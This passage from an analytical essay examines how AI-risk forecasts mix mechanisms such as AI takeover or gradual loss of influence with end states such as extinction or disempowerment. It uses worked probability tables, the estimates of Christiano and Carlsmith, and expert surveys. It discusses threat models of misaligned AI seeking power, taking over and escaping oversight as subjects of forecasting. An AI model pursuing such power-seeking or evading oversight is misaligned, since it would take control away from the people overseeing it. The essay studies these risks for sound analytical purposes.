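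Only two of the six consequences resemble end states: human extinction after sudden loss of control, and lost autonomy after gradual loss of control. The other four, such as mass death, leave recovery possible. Because each risk has just one example consequence, a reader could easily conclude that sudden loss of control means extinction and gradual loss of control means a powerless population, though either could lead to the other outcome. Chin says that each pathway is only one possible scenario, but a table with room for several consequences would make this clearer.

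**Threat models.** Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, separates mechanisms from end states in his definitions. A threat model examines the mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe, and the catastrophe is the outcome. In his example, AI systems seek and acquire power, and then cause either extinction or disempowerment. His own model, in which harms such as disinformation and inequality make each other worse, separates the two slightly less clearly. He says that the harms might "cause or constitute" a catastrophe, so the same harms could be the mechanism in one future and part of the end state in another.

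### Verdicts

| Classification | What the entries go by | An event that fits two entries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin's six risks | Weapons, things damaged and conditions | An AI system escapes control and releases a pathogen | Mixed |
| The EU's four systemic risks | Three processes and a condition | A model that nobody can shut down attacks a power grid | Mildly mixed |
| Slattery and colleagues, domains | Causes, failures and harms | A race between companies leaves people with no say | Mixed |
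| Slattery and colleagues, causal taxonomy | Who or what, intent and timing, kept separate | None, because unclear cases go under "Other" | Cause only |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Source of the risk | Somebody deliberately releases a rogue AI | Cause only, with overlaps |
| Critch and Russell | Accountability of the creators | None, because each question has two answers | Cause only |
| Kasirzadeh | Causal pathway | A sudden takeover of a society already dependent on AI | Mechanism only, with a blurred border |
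| Grey and Segerie | Cause and severity, kept separate | Value lock-in is both a cause and a permanent result | Two bases, not fully separate |
| Chin's hazard, event and consequence | Three separate entries for each risk | None, since the entries are stages of one scenario | Separate, but with one consequence each |

The mixed lists usually include some form of lost influence, such as loss of control, loss of autonomy or dystopia, among the mechanisms. Extinction is rarely mistaken for a mechanism because nothing further happens to humanity afterwards, whereas people who have lost their influence may be unable to prevent the next disaster. Stix and colleagues had the opposite problem, with pandemics and a war in their list of outcomes.

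## How does the mixture distort probability estimates?

Mixing mechanisms with end states can make AI risk look several times larger or smaller than a forecaster believes it is. A joint table makes these mistakes easy to see. It has a row for each mechanism and a column for each end state, and each cell holds the probability that the mechanism occurs and leads to that end state.

The numbers in the table below are invented. The table covers an AI takeover (10%), an engineered pandemic (6%) and a gradual loss of influence to machines (12%). For simplicity, it assumes that at most one of the three happens, that nothing else can cause a permanent loss, and that civilisation never collapses for good.

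| Mechanism | Probability | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 10% × 25% = 2.5% | 10% × 65% = 6.5% | 10% × 10% = 1% |
| Engineered pandemic | 6% | 6% × 5% = 0.3% | 6% × 10% = 0.6% | 6% × 85% = 5.1% |
| Gradual loss of influence | 12% | 12% × 2% = 0.24% | 12% × 48% = 5.76% | 12% × 50% = 6% |
| Total | 28% | 3.04% | 12.86% | 12.1% |

In the other 72% of futures, none of the three mechanisms occurs. The total of each column is the probability of that end state, and it comes from adding up every route to it:

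P(end state) = Σ P(mechanism) × P(end state | mechanism),

where the vertical bar means "given". For extinction, this is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.06 × 0.05 + 0.12 × 0.02, or 3.04%. Extinction and permanent disempowerment together come to 15.9%.

### Four mistakes

Adding up the rows gives 28%, the chance that one of the three mechanisms happens. A newspaper that reported this as the chance of AI wiping out humanity would overstate the risk of extinction by a factor of more than nine. Outcomes in which humanity recovers make up 12.1 of the 28 percentage points.

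A list that mixes causes and results produces an even larger number. Suppose a list gives the correct probability for each of five risks: takeover, pandemic, gradual loss of influence, extinction and permanent disempowerment. The probabilities add up to 43.9%, although the permanent outcomes total only 15.9%. The sum counts every permanent loss twice, once under its cause and once under its result, and every recovery once (2 × 15.9 + 12.1 = 43.9). The error is easy to miss because the total is below 100%.

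Halving the sum wouldn't correct the double counting, because the amount depends on which entries are on the list. If the list leaves out gradual loss of influence but keeps the other four entries, they add up to 31.9%, while only 22% of futures contain at least one of them. Correcting the sum therefore requires the whole table.

Leaving out a mechanism does the opposite, and the size of the effect depends on the end state. If the forecaster omits gradual loss of influence, perhaps because no single event marks it, the estimated probability of extinction barely changes (from 3.04% to 2.8%), but that of permanent disempowerment falls by nearly half (from 12.86% to 7.1%).

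"P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, and its meaning varies from speaker to speaker. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a post criticising Soares and Yudkowsky's book, uses it to mean the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, which the post puts at 2.6%. The post gives a separate figure of maybe about 8% for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. If the two don't overlap, the chance of those end states is about 10.6%, four times the stated P(doom), so anyone who repeats only the 2.6% leaves out three quarters of the risk.

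The remaining mistake is to treat a conditional probability as an overall one. In the invented table, a takeover has a 25% chance of ending in extinction, the same as Greenblatt's estimate. Quoting that 25% as the overall risk of extinction gives a figure about eight times the table's 3.04%. Reversing the condition is a similar mistake. About 82% of the extinction risk in the table comes from takeovers (2.5 out of 3.04), but only 25% of takeovers end in extinction.

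### When mechanisms overlap

The table assumes that only one mechanism can happen, but an AI system might release a pathogen to help it seize power, or take over a society that has already handed most of its decisions to machines. If the mechanisms can coincide, the chance that at least one happens is between 12% and 28%.

The probability that at least one of the three mechanisms occurs can't be lower than 12%, because gradual loss of influence alone is that likely. It would be exactly 12% if every takeover and every pandemic happened in a future where people were also gradually losing their influence. It would be 28% if no two mechanisms occurred in the same future. If the mechanisms were independent, it would be 1 − (0.9 × 0.94 × 0.88), or about 25.6%.

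The end states narrow this range a little. Each future has only one end state, so a takeover that ends in disempowerment can share a future only with a pandemic or a gradual loss of influence that also ends there. Takeover leads to disempowerment in 6.5% of futures and gradual loss of influence does so in only 5.76%, so some takeovers must fall outside the gradual futures. If every cell in the table still holds, the limits are:

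| | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2.5% | 3.04% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 6.5% | 12.86% |
| Recovery | 6% | 12.1% |
| Any of the three mechanisms | 15% | 28% |

Each minimum is the largest value in its column. Overlap between mechanisms hardly affects the extinction estimate, because nearly all of it comes from one mechanism, but it could halve the disempowerment estimate, which has two large sources. Forecasters who give separate probabilities for several mechanisms should therefore say how often they expect the mechanisms to occur together.

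### Christiano's nested figures

Paul Christiano published a set of probabilities in 2023, largely because some people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast, which he doesn't name. The probabilities overlap by design. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, quotes him telling the *Bankless* podcast that there was maybe a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. The headline gives only the top of his range, and "apocalypse" obscures that his estimate combined a mechanism, takeover, with a death toll.

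In writing, Christiano gives separate figures for these. He gives a 22% chance of an AI takeover, made up of 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that AI builds later. He gives a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, which he defines as AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Of that, 11 percentage points come from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. He gives a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years, made up of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other mass death, and 15% for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

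| Part of the 46% | Probability | Takeover? | Most people die within ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover with mass death | 11% | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover without mass death in that time | 11% | Yes | No |
| Mass death without a takeover | 9% | No | Yes |
| Other irreversible damage | 15% | No | No |
| Total | 46% | 22% | 20% |

Adding Christiano's three main numbers gives 88% (22 + 20 + 46), but the 46% already contains the other two. The sum counts the first row of the table three times, the next two rows twice and the last row once. The mistake is easy to miss because 88% is a possible probability. Another forecaster, commenting on Christiano's figures, gave 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for things being fine and 33% for something that fits none of his categories. Those add up to 124% because takeover is part of doom and so is counted twice, and a total above 100% makes the overlap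 obvious.

Christiano also switches between severity and end state. He first defines the 9% as the chance that *most* humans (more than half) die for reasons other than takeover, but he calls it "additional extinction probability" when he adds it to the 46%. He acknowledged in the comments that this was imprecise and that he had assumed the two were very similar. A war that killed 60% of people but was followed by a full recovery would belong in the 20% but not in the 46%. If such wars are a large part of the 9%, his total is too high.

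Because of the ten-year limit, Christiano's figures give only a minimum for the fraction of takeovers that kill most people. Dividing 11% by 22% gives half, but a commenter pointed out that the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, because it is part of the 20%, whereas the 22% for takeover has no stated limit. If takeovers that kill most people later have a probability of, say, 3%, the correct fraction is 14/22, or about 64%. Christiano replied to a similar question that almost all of his takeover probability falls within the ten years. The deaths could still come later, since an AI could take over in year nine and leave most people alive until year twelve.

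Comparisons between forecasters have the same problem. According to another commenter, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put P(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. The commenter calculated that extinction by 2050 therefore makes up at least three quarters of Buterin's P(doom). For Christiano, the commenter put the share below 20/46, or 43%, because the 20% covers outcomes that kill most people, not only those that kill everyone. The two forecasts also cover different periods. If powerful AI arrived in 2045 and killed everybody in 2054, the extinction would fall within Christiano's ten years but after Buterin's deadline.

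The remaining 54% includes bad futures as well as good ones. For example, a dictatorship that lasted a thousand years and then fell would be counted there, because the dictatorship would not be irreversible.

Christiano's estimates also depend on what people do. He thought AI systems built by humans would have about a 50% chance of taking over if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% when he took likely efforts into account. Both are estimates of takeover, so quoting the 50% without its condition would more than triple the stated risk. He warned that he gives different numbers on different days and that readers should treat them as having "0.5 significant figures". With numbers that rough, the difference between a total of 46% and 50% doesn't matter much, but adding up overlapping numbers raised the total to 88%.

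### Carlsmith's chain

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) follows a single route instead of listing several outcomes. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives six premises about the world by 2070. He estimates the probability of each one assuming all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six estimates gives the probability that all the premises are true.

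| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of the chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
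| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's chain of premises reaches an end state at premise 5, and premise 6 is about how bad that end state is. He defines an existential catastrophe by how much value the future loses, so his 95% for premise 6 is a judgement about value, and he says he hasn't thought about it very much.

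He mentions several reasons someone might reject premise 6. For example, intelligent systems might tend to arrive at similar, good goals, or the AI systems that replaced us might be conscious and happy. He also stresses that he means *unintentional* disempowerment. Sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be right, but people should choose it knowingly.

Separating the two premises shows people where they disagree. Suppose someone accepts the first five numbers but, like Matthew Barnett, thinks that life without power would probably be comfortable and acceptable, and so gives premise 6 only 30%. The probability of disempowerment is still 5.4%, but the probability of an existential catastrophe falls to 1.6%. A single P(doom) would make this look like a disagreement about what AI systems will do.

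Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of the argument with three premises. The last premise, which he gives a probability of 20%, is that AI systems will disempower people "at a scale that constitutes existential catastrophe". The result is nearly the same (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.2, or 4.6%), but a reader can no longer tell how much of the 20% is about events and how much is about value.

Neither version distinguishes extinction from disempowerment that people survive. Carlsmith lists extinction as one way for AI systems to disempower people, so his 5.4% covers both outcomes. To get a probability of extinction, you would also need to estimate how likely disempowerment is to include extinction.

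In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes a small slip of this kind in an otherwise careful restatement of the argument. He also keeps disempowerment and catastrophe as separate premises, and he objects to the earlier claim that AI systems will seek power on a catastrophic scale. But when he lists ways to reject the last premise, he suggests arguing that "a future without humanity would not be catastrophic". That argument applies to extinction, but someone who expects humanity to survive without power needs a different one.

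Thorstad also states the premises without the condition that the earlier ones hold, which is fine for his purposes but would matter to anyone estimating probabilities. In Carlsmith's chain, premise 5 has a probability of 40% if the earlier premises hold, but only 5.4% overall. Multiplying the overall probabilities would count the same doubts repeatedly and give a result that is far too low.

### How far to trust the 5%

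Carlsmith's estimate varied widely from the start. Using low and high values for each premise, he got results from about 0.1% to 40% in his 2021 draft, and from about 1% to 40% in the version with the 2022 update. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but didn't change the figures for the six premises, which still multiply to about 5%.

The update must reflect more than a belief that powerful AI is coming sooner, because even if premise 1 were certain, the product would rise only to 7.9%. Doubling either premise 3 or premise 5 to 80% alone would raise the product above 10%, and so would smaller increases in several premises at once.

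He treats his estimate as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He doesn't include AI systems that help the wrong people gain power, or misaligned systems that cause a catastrophe without seeking power. In a joint table, the 5% would therefore belong to one or a few cells in the takeover row, and the total for the column would be higher.

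Wei Dai, commenting on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), warned that a risk estimate can shrink because someone defines its category narrowly. If someone reclassifies a risk from "misaligned AI" to "AI in general", the estimate for misaligned AI falls but the world is no safer. He wanted people who estimate one risk to estimate the total as well. Carlsmith said in reply to another commenter that he was also worried about misuse but wanted to concentrate on misalignment.

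Rob Bensinger had a different objection in the same discussion. A 5% risk of catastrophe means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which seemed far too confident to him. He suspected the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, so each extra step lowers the combined probability. *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk* similarly warns that breaking the risk into steps may bias readers towards low estimates. The alternative is to ask how likely humanity is to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

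Carlsmith replied that leaving out the steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. That seems right, but it doesn't remove the bias. A joint table helps with part of the problem because it adds up separate routes instead of using a single chain to represent them all. But each row still needs its own chain, and a forecaster who sets the probability of every step too low will underestimate every row.

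### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate P(doom) by asking how humanity might survive. They describe four possibilities:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
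- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have that goal.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, P(doom) is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, P(doom) is 0.01%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%.

The three philosophers think that the risk is at least about 5% and that figures as low as 0.01% are unreasonable. They point out that even if the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving us, alignment or oversight must have at least a 75% chance of working in the remaining cases to keep the risk at or below 5% (0.2 × 0.25).

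*AI Survival Stories* states that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times more likely than the pessimist does. But 6,561 is the ratio between their probabilities of destruction, which are 0.6561 for the pessimist and 0.0001 for the optimist. Their probabilities of survival are about 34% and 99.99%, so the optimist considers survival only about three times as likely.

The calculation has a single outcome, "humanity is destroyed", which includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It leaves out what Cappelen and colleagues call mere loss of control, where AI systems hold political power but people still have a good deal of freedom in their own lives. They also set aside how AI systems would destroy humanity, whether by weapons, a virus or gradual economic disempowerment.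 In the joint table, their estimate combines several columns of end states and is not divided into rows by mechanism.

They say that readers can substitute their own terms without affecting the arguments, although a stricter idea of doom will have a lower probability. The method does work with other terms, but the probability estimates for one term can't be reused for another. They suggest that readers more interested in catastrophes that kill millions can replace P(doom) with "P(gloom)". But oversight that catches every plot to destroy humanity might still miss one that kills 10 million people, so a 50% estimate of its success against the first would be too high for the second. Similarly, someone who counts political rule by AI as doom should lower their estimate that alignment works, since an AI system could be kind enough to leave people alone in their private lives and still refuse to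 give up power.

| Future | Christiano's 46% | Carlsmith's 5% | "Destroyed", for Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes over and kills everyone | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Misaligned AI rules permanently but leaves people free in private life | Counts | Almost always counts | Doesn't count |
| Terrorists use powerful AI to kill everyone | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
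| A few people use obedient AI to set up a permanent dictatorship | Counts | Doesn't count | Unclear |
| Period | Ten years from powerful AI | Until 2070 | A few thousand years |

Carlsmith's original 5% and the "at least 5%" of Cappelen and colleagues cover different futures over very different periods, so the similar figures don't show agreement. Carlsmith says later dates would raise his estimate, so it would be higher if extended to a few thousand years. Leaving out futures in which AI systems rule but people run their own lives would then lower it, by an amount that can't be worked out from his premises.

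## What happens when a survey question joins a mechanism to an end state?

When a survey question names a mechanism as well as an end state, people can give it a higher probability than a broader question about the end state alone. This seems to have happened in a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. A journal version was published in 2025 (Grace, Sandkühler et al.).

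### Three versions of one question

Each respondent received one of three questions at random, all about how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions named different causes, and one had a time limit.

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Mean | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
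| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

If people can't control AI and it wipes them out, then AI advances have wiped them out. The reverse isn't true, since terrorists could kill everyone with an AI system that does what they tell it to. The outcome in the control question therefore can't be more probable than the one in the general question, but its mean estimate was 3.2 points higher. The same thing happened in 2022, when the means were 20.5% for the control question (162 answers) and 15.7% for the general one (149 answers).

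Subtracting the second mean from the first should give the risk from AI that people can control, but the result is minus 3.2%, which is impossible. The time limit also makes the question narrower, and there the mean fell, as it should, from 16.2% to 14.4%.

### Is the gap just noise?

No respondent was inconsistent, because each saw only one version. The group that answered the control question might have contained more pessimists. The published figures allow a rough check of this.

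The standard error of a mean measures how much the mean would typically vary from one random sample to the next. It is the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the answers, divided by the square root of the number of answers. For the general question in 2023 this is 23/√1,321, or about 0.63 points, and for the control question it is 26/√661, or about 1.01. The standard error of the difference is √(0.63² + 1.01²), or about 1.19 points. The 3.2-point gap is 2.7 times that. If the two wordings had the same average, chance would produce a gap at least that big, in either direction, less than 1% of the time.

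The 2022 gap was bigger, at 4.8 points, but the groups were much smaller, so it is only about 1.8 standard errors and could fairly easily be noise on its own. The effect is probably real, since the gap was in the same direction in both years, but it is modest. It is weaker when measured by the share answering 10% or more, where the difference between 47% and 51% is only about 1.7 standard errors.

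The medians exaggerate the difference between the two questions. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. Just over half did so on the control question, and just under half on the general question.

Other wording effects in the survey are far larger. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do the same for every *occupation* only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify, and Grace and colleagues don't know what accounts for it. They also mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The gap between 16.2% and 19.4% is therefore more useful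 as a warning about the survey method than as a measure of danger.

### Did it happen again in 2024?

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the general question, and a mean of 18.2% for all three versions combined (1,489 answers).

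These figures don't show whether the gap persisted. If AI Impacts divided the respondents as it did in 2023, with about half getting the general question, the other two versions together must have averaged about 18.1%. The control question could have averaged 21% and the 100-year question 15%, which would repeat the 2023 pattern, or both could have averaged 18%.

The general question's median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, while its mean rose by only about two points. Across the three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the general question's median had probably only just reached 10%. It would be badly misleading to say that researchers' fears had doubled in a year.

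### Why naming a cause might raise the estimate

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with much the same structure. They asked one group how likely it was that year that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people. Every flood of the second kind is also one of the first kind, but the average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake with the flood. An earthquake makes the disaster easier to picture. Tversky and Kahneman gave the name conjunction fallacy to the mistake of judging two things together more likely than one of them alone.

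In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general explanation, that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Spelling out the possibilities a description covers, which they called unpacking, tends to raise the probability people give it. When they asked students for the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes, the average answer was 58%. When they asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%.

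The phrase "future AI advances" covers war, terrorism, misaligned AI and gradual loss of influence without listing them, so a busy researcher filling in a questionnaire may not think of them all. "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" immediately brings a particular scenario to mind.

There are other possible explanations, though, and the survey doesn't test them:

- The control question mentions "future advanced AI systems", which might lead people to assume that such systems will exist. The general question leaves them to allow for the chance that AI never gets that far.
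- The mechanism in the control question is close to part of the end state. If people can't control AI systems that run the world, they have arguably already lost their power. Respondents may have treated the step from one to the other as nearly automatic.

A better test would give another group the general wording with the causes spelled out, such as "future AI advances, including misuse, war and human inability to control AI". If that wording scored at least as high as the control question, unpacking would be the more likely explanation.

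There is a hint of unpacking elsewhere in the 2023 survey. All respondents were also asked to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%. This category should include extinction and anything similarly severe, and the question assumes that the powerful machines get built, so the mean should be at least about as high as the general question's 16.2%.

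The five-way question may produce lower estimates of disaster because it spells out the alternatives. People who have to assign probabilities to "on balance good" and "more or less neutral" have less left for disaster. Grace and colleagues note that the answers to the two questions are close, and suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind were extinction or disempowerment. That fits the medians, which were both 5%, but fits the means poorly. The trends also differ, with the mean for "extremely bad" falling from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023 while the mean for the general question hardly moved.

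### Extinction "or" disempowerment

All three versions also join two end states. Each respondent gave a single number for extinction or severe disempowerment, so extinction could make up nearly all of the 16.2% mean or hardly any of it, and no calculation can recover the split. Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction wouldn't help, because it applies only to takeovers by misaligned AI.

The word "similarly" makes the answer depend on a value judgement as well as a forecast. Suppose two researchers both expect a 2% chance that AI kills everyone and a 20% chance that people end up comfortable but permanently powerless. One thinks powerlessness is about as bad as extinction and answers 22%. The other agrees with Matthew Barnett that it would be acceptable, and answers 2%.

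This problem arose in a February 2026 survey, in which 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk, all attendees of the same summit, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Some explained how they had read the question. One put extinction alone below 10% but thought disempowerment considerably more likely, and not necessarily bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if the preferences humans would have on reflection still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around.

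News reports often omit the second end state. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported that the 2023 survey found a 5% chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity. The 5% is the median for the general question, which doesn't mention control. The question that mentions control had a median of 10%, and neither figure is for extinction alone.

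The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts a similar joined question. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the question defined "the downfall of humanity" as extinction by 2050 or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, gave the highest answers, between 60% and 80%. Readers can't tell whether the professors expect extinction or loss of control.

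### Asking separately

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting studies, has done better on this point. In a 2022 tournament it asked about catastrophe and extinction separately, and defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Grace and colleagues give the medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100: 0.38% for superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records, and 3% for AI experts. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were about 2% and 12%. A reader can see that both groups thought AI was several times more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than all of it. (Dividing the medians gives only a rough ratio, as the middle person on one question needn't be the middle person on the other.)

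The institute's 2024 study of disagreement about AI risk brought together worried and sceptical people. The worried group's median probability for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two groups were much closer when asked about a wider set of bad outcomes and about the next 1,000 years. Part of their apparent disagreement about whether AI was dangerous was about how soon harm would occur and which outcomes count.

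The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a survey from May and June 2026. The survey keeps the 10% threshold and asks the same people about a catastrophe caused by AI and one from any cause. It also asks them to imagine different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at physical and cognitive tasks.

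| Median expert's estimate of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The institute also calculated the ratio between each expert's two answers, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. Asking each expert both questions is much better than giving each version to a different group, because researchers can spot anyone who rates the part as more likely than the whole. It doesn't guarantee consistent answers, though. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, most people rated "bank teller and feminist" as more likely than "bank teller" even when they saw both options.

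Attributing a catastrophe to AI still depends on judgement. Some experts who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated the non-AI routes as substantial risks in their own right. If an AI-assisted pandemic spreads because of a war that has nothing to do with AI, the two groups would probably count it differently.

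The threshold counts only deaths, though, so it leaves out permanent disempowerment in which nobody dies.

### Five percent of what?

Even the meaning of "catastrophe" varies greatly between panels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by MIT researchers, consulted 272 experts, only 9 of whom said they worked at a leading AI company. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that these experts judged 18 of 24 risk categories more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. That sounds far more alarming than the 1% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for the same year, even assuming rapid progress.

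The MIT study counted any event with more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about AI killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage, which it calls a *smaller-scale* harm event. Its median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050. A cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would be a catastrophe in the MIT study and a smaller-scale event in the Institute's.

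The 18 probabilities come to more than 180%, because the categories overlap. Weapons and cyberattacks, for instance, stand alongside inequality and unemployment.

Some questions ask how much concern a scenario deserves, not how probable it is. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey, about 70% of researchers thought that dangerous groups getting hold of powerful tools such as engineered viruses deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with the wrong goals. As Grace and colleagues point out about the same question in 2023, a scenario might be concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. The gap therefore doesn't show that researchers think misuse is more dangerous than misalignment, since an expert could think misaligned AI less likely but much worse.

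### Why individual P(doom) figures don't compare

In September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about extinction, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. In October, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, but he set no deadline (Irving, 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

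A hypothetical forecaster with fixed beliefs can show how much the questions matter. She gives an 8% chance that AI eventually kills everyone, a 6% chance that it does so before 2100, and a 2% chance that it does so in the next ten years. She gives a 15% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity before 2100 while people survive, and thinks a third of those futures would be about as bad as extinction. She also gives a 3% chance that something other than AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

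| Question | Published answer | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: AI causes extinction within ten years | Over 10% | 2% |
| Irving: everyone dies because of AI, no deadline | About 50% | 8% |
| Grace and colleagues, general question: AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no deadline | Mean 16.2%, median 5% | 8% + 5% = 13% |
| The 59 safety leaders: extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | Mean 34%, median 25% | 6% + 15% + 3% = 24% |

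Her answers range from 2% to 24% even though her beliefs stay the same. She gives her highest answer to the last question, despite its deadline, because it doesn't mention AI or require the disempowerment to be severe. The safety leaders, whose median was 25%, and the AI researchers, whose median was 5%, also answered different questions. The groups themselves differ too, since the summit's attendees mostly work on these risks and were presumably more worried to begin with.

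Irving's figure is about five times Hubinger's minimum, but her two answers to their questions differ by a factor of four only because one has a deadline. If Hubinger expects much of the danger to come more than ten years from now, he and Irving might not disagree much. Christiano's 46% for an irreversibly bad future looks very close to Irving's 50%, but less than half of that 46% comes from outcomes in which most people die within ten years of powerful AI.

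Even statements without numbers can change meaning on the way to a headline. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. The headline refers to extinction, but an irreversible loss of control needn't kill anyone.

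## How does the mixture distort scenario comparisons and the choice of safeguards?

Which AI catastrophe looks most dangerous depends on whether people rank mechanisms by likelihood or by outcome. In the invented joint table above, gradual loss of influence is the most likely of the three mechanisms, but AI takeover accounts for more extinction and permanent disempowerment.

| Ranked by | First | Second | Third |
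|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | Gradual loss of influence, 12% | AI takeover, 10% | Engineered pandemic, 6% |
| Extinction | AI takeover, 2.5% | Engineered pandemic, 0.3% | Gradual loss of influence, 0.24% |
| Permanent disempowerment | AI takeover, 6.5% | Gradual loss of influence, 5.76% | Engineered pandemic, 0.6% |
| Recovery | Gradual loss of influence, 6% | Engineered pandemic, 5.1% | AI takeover, 1% |

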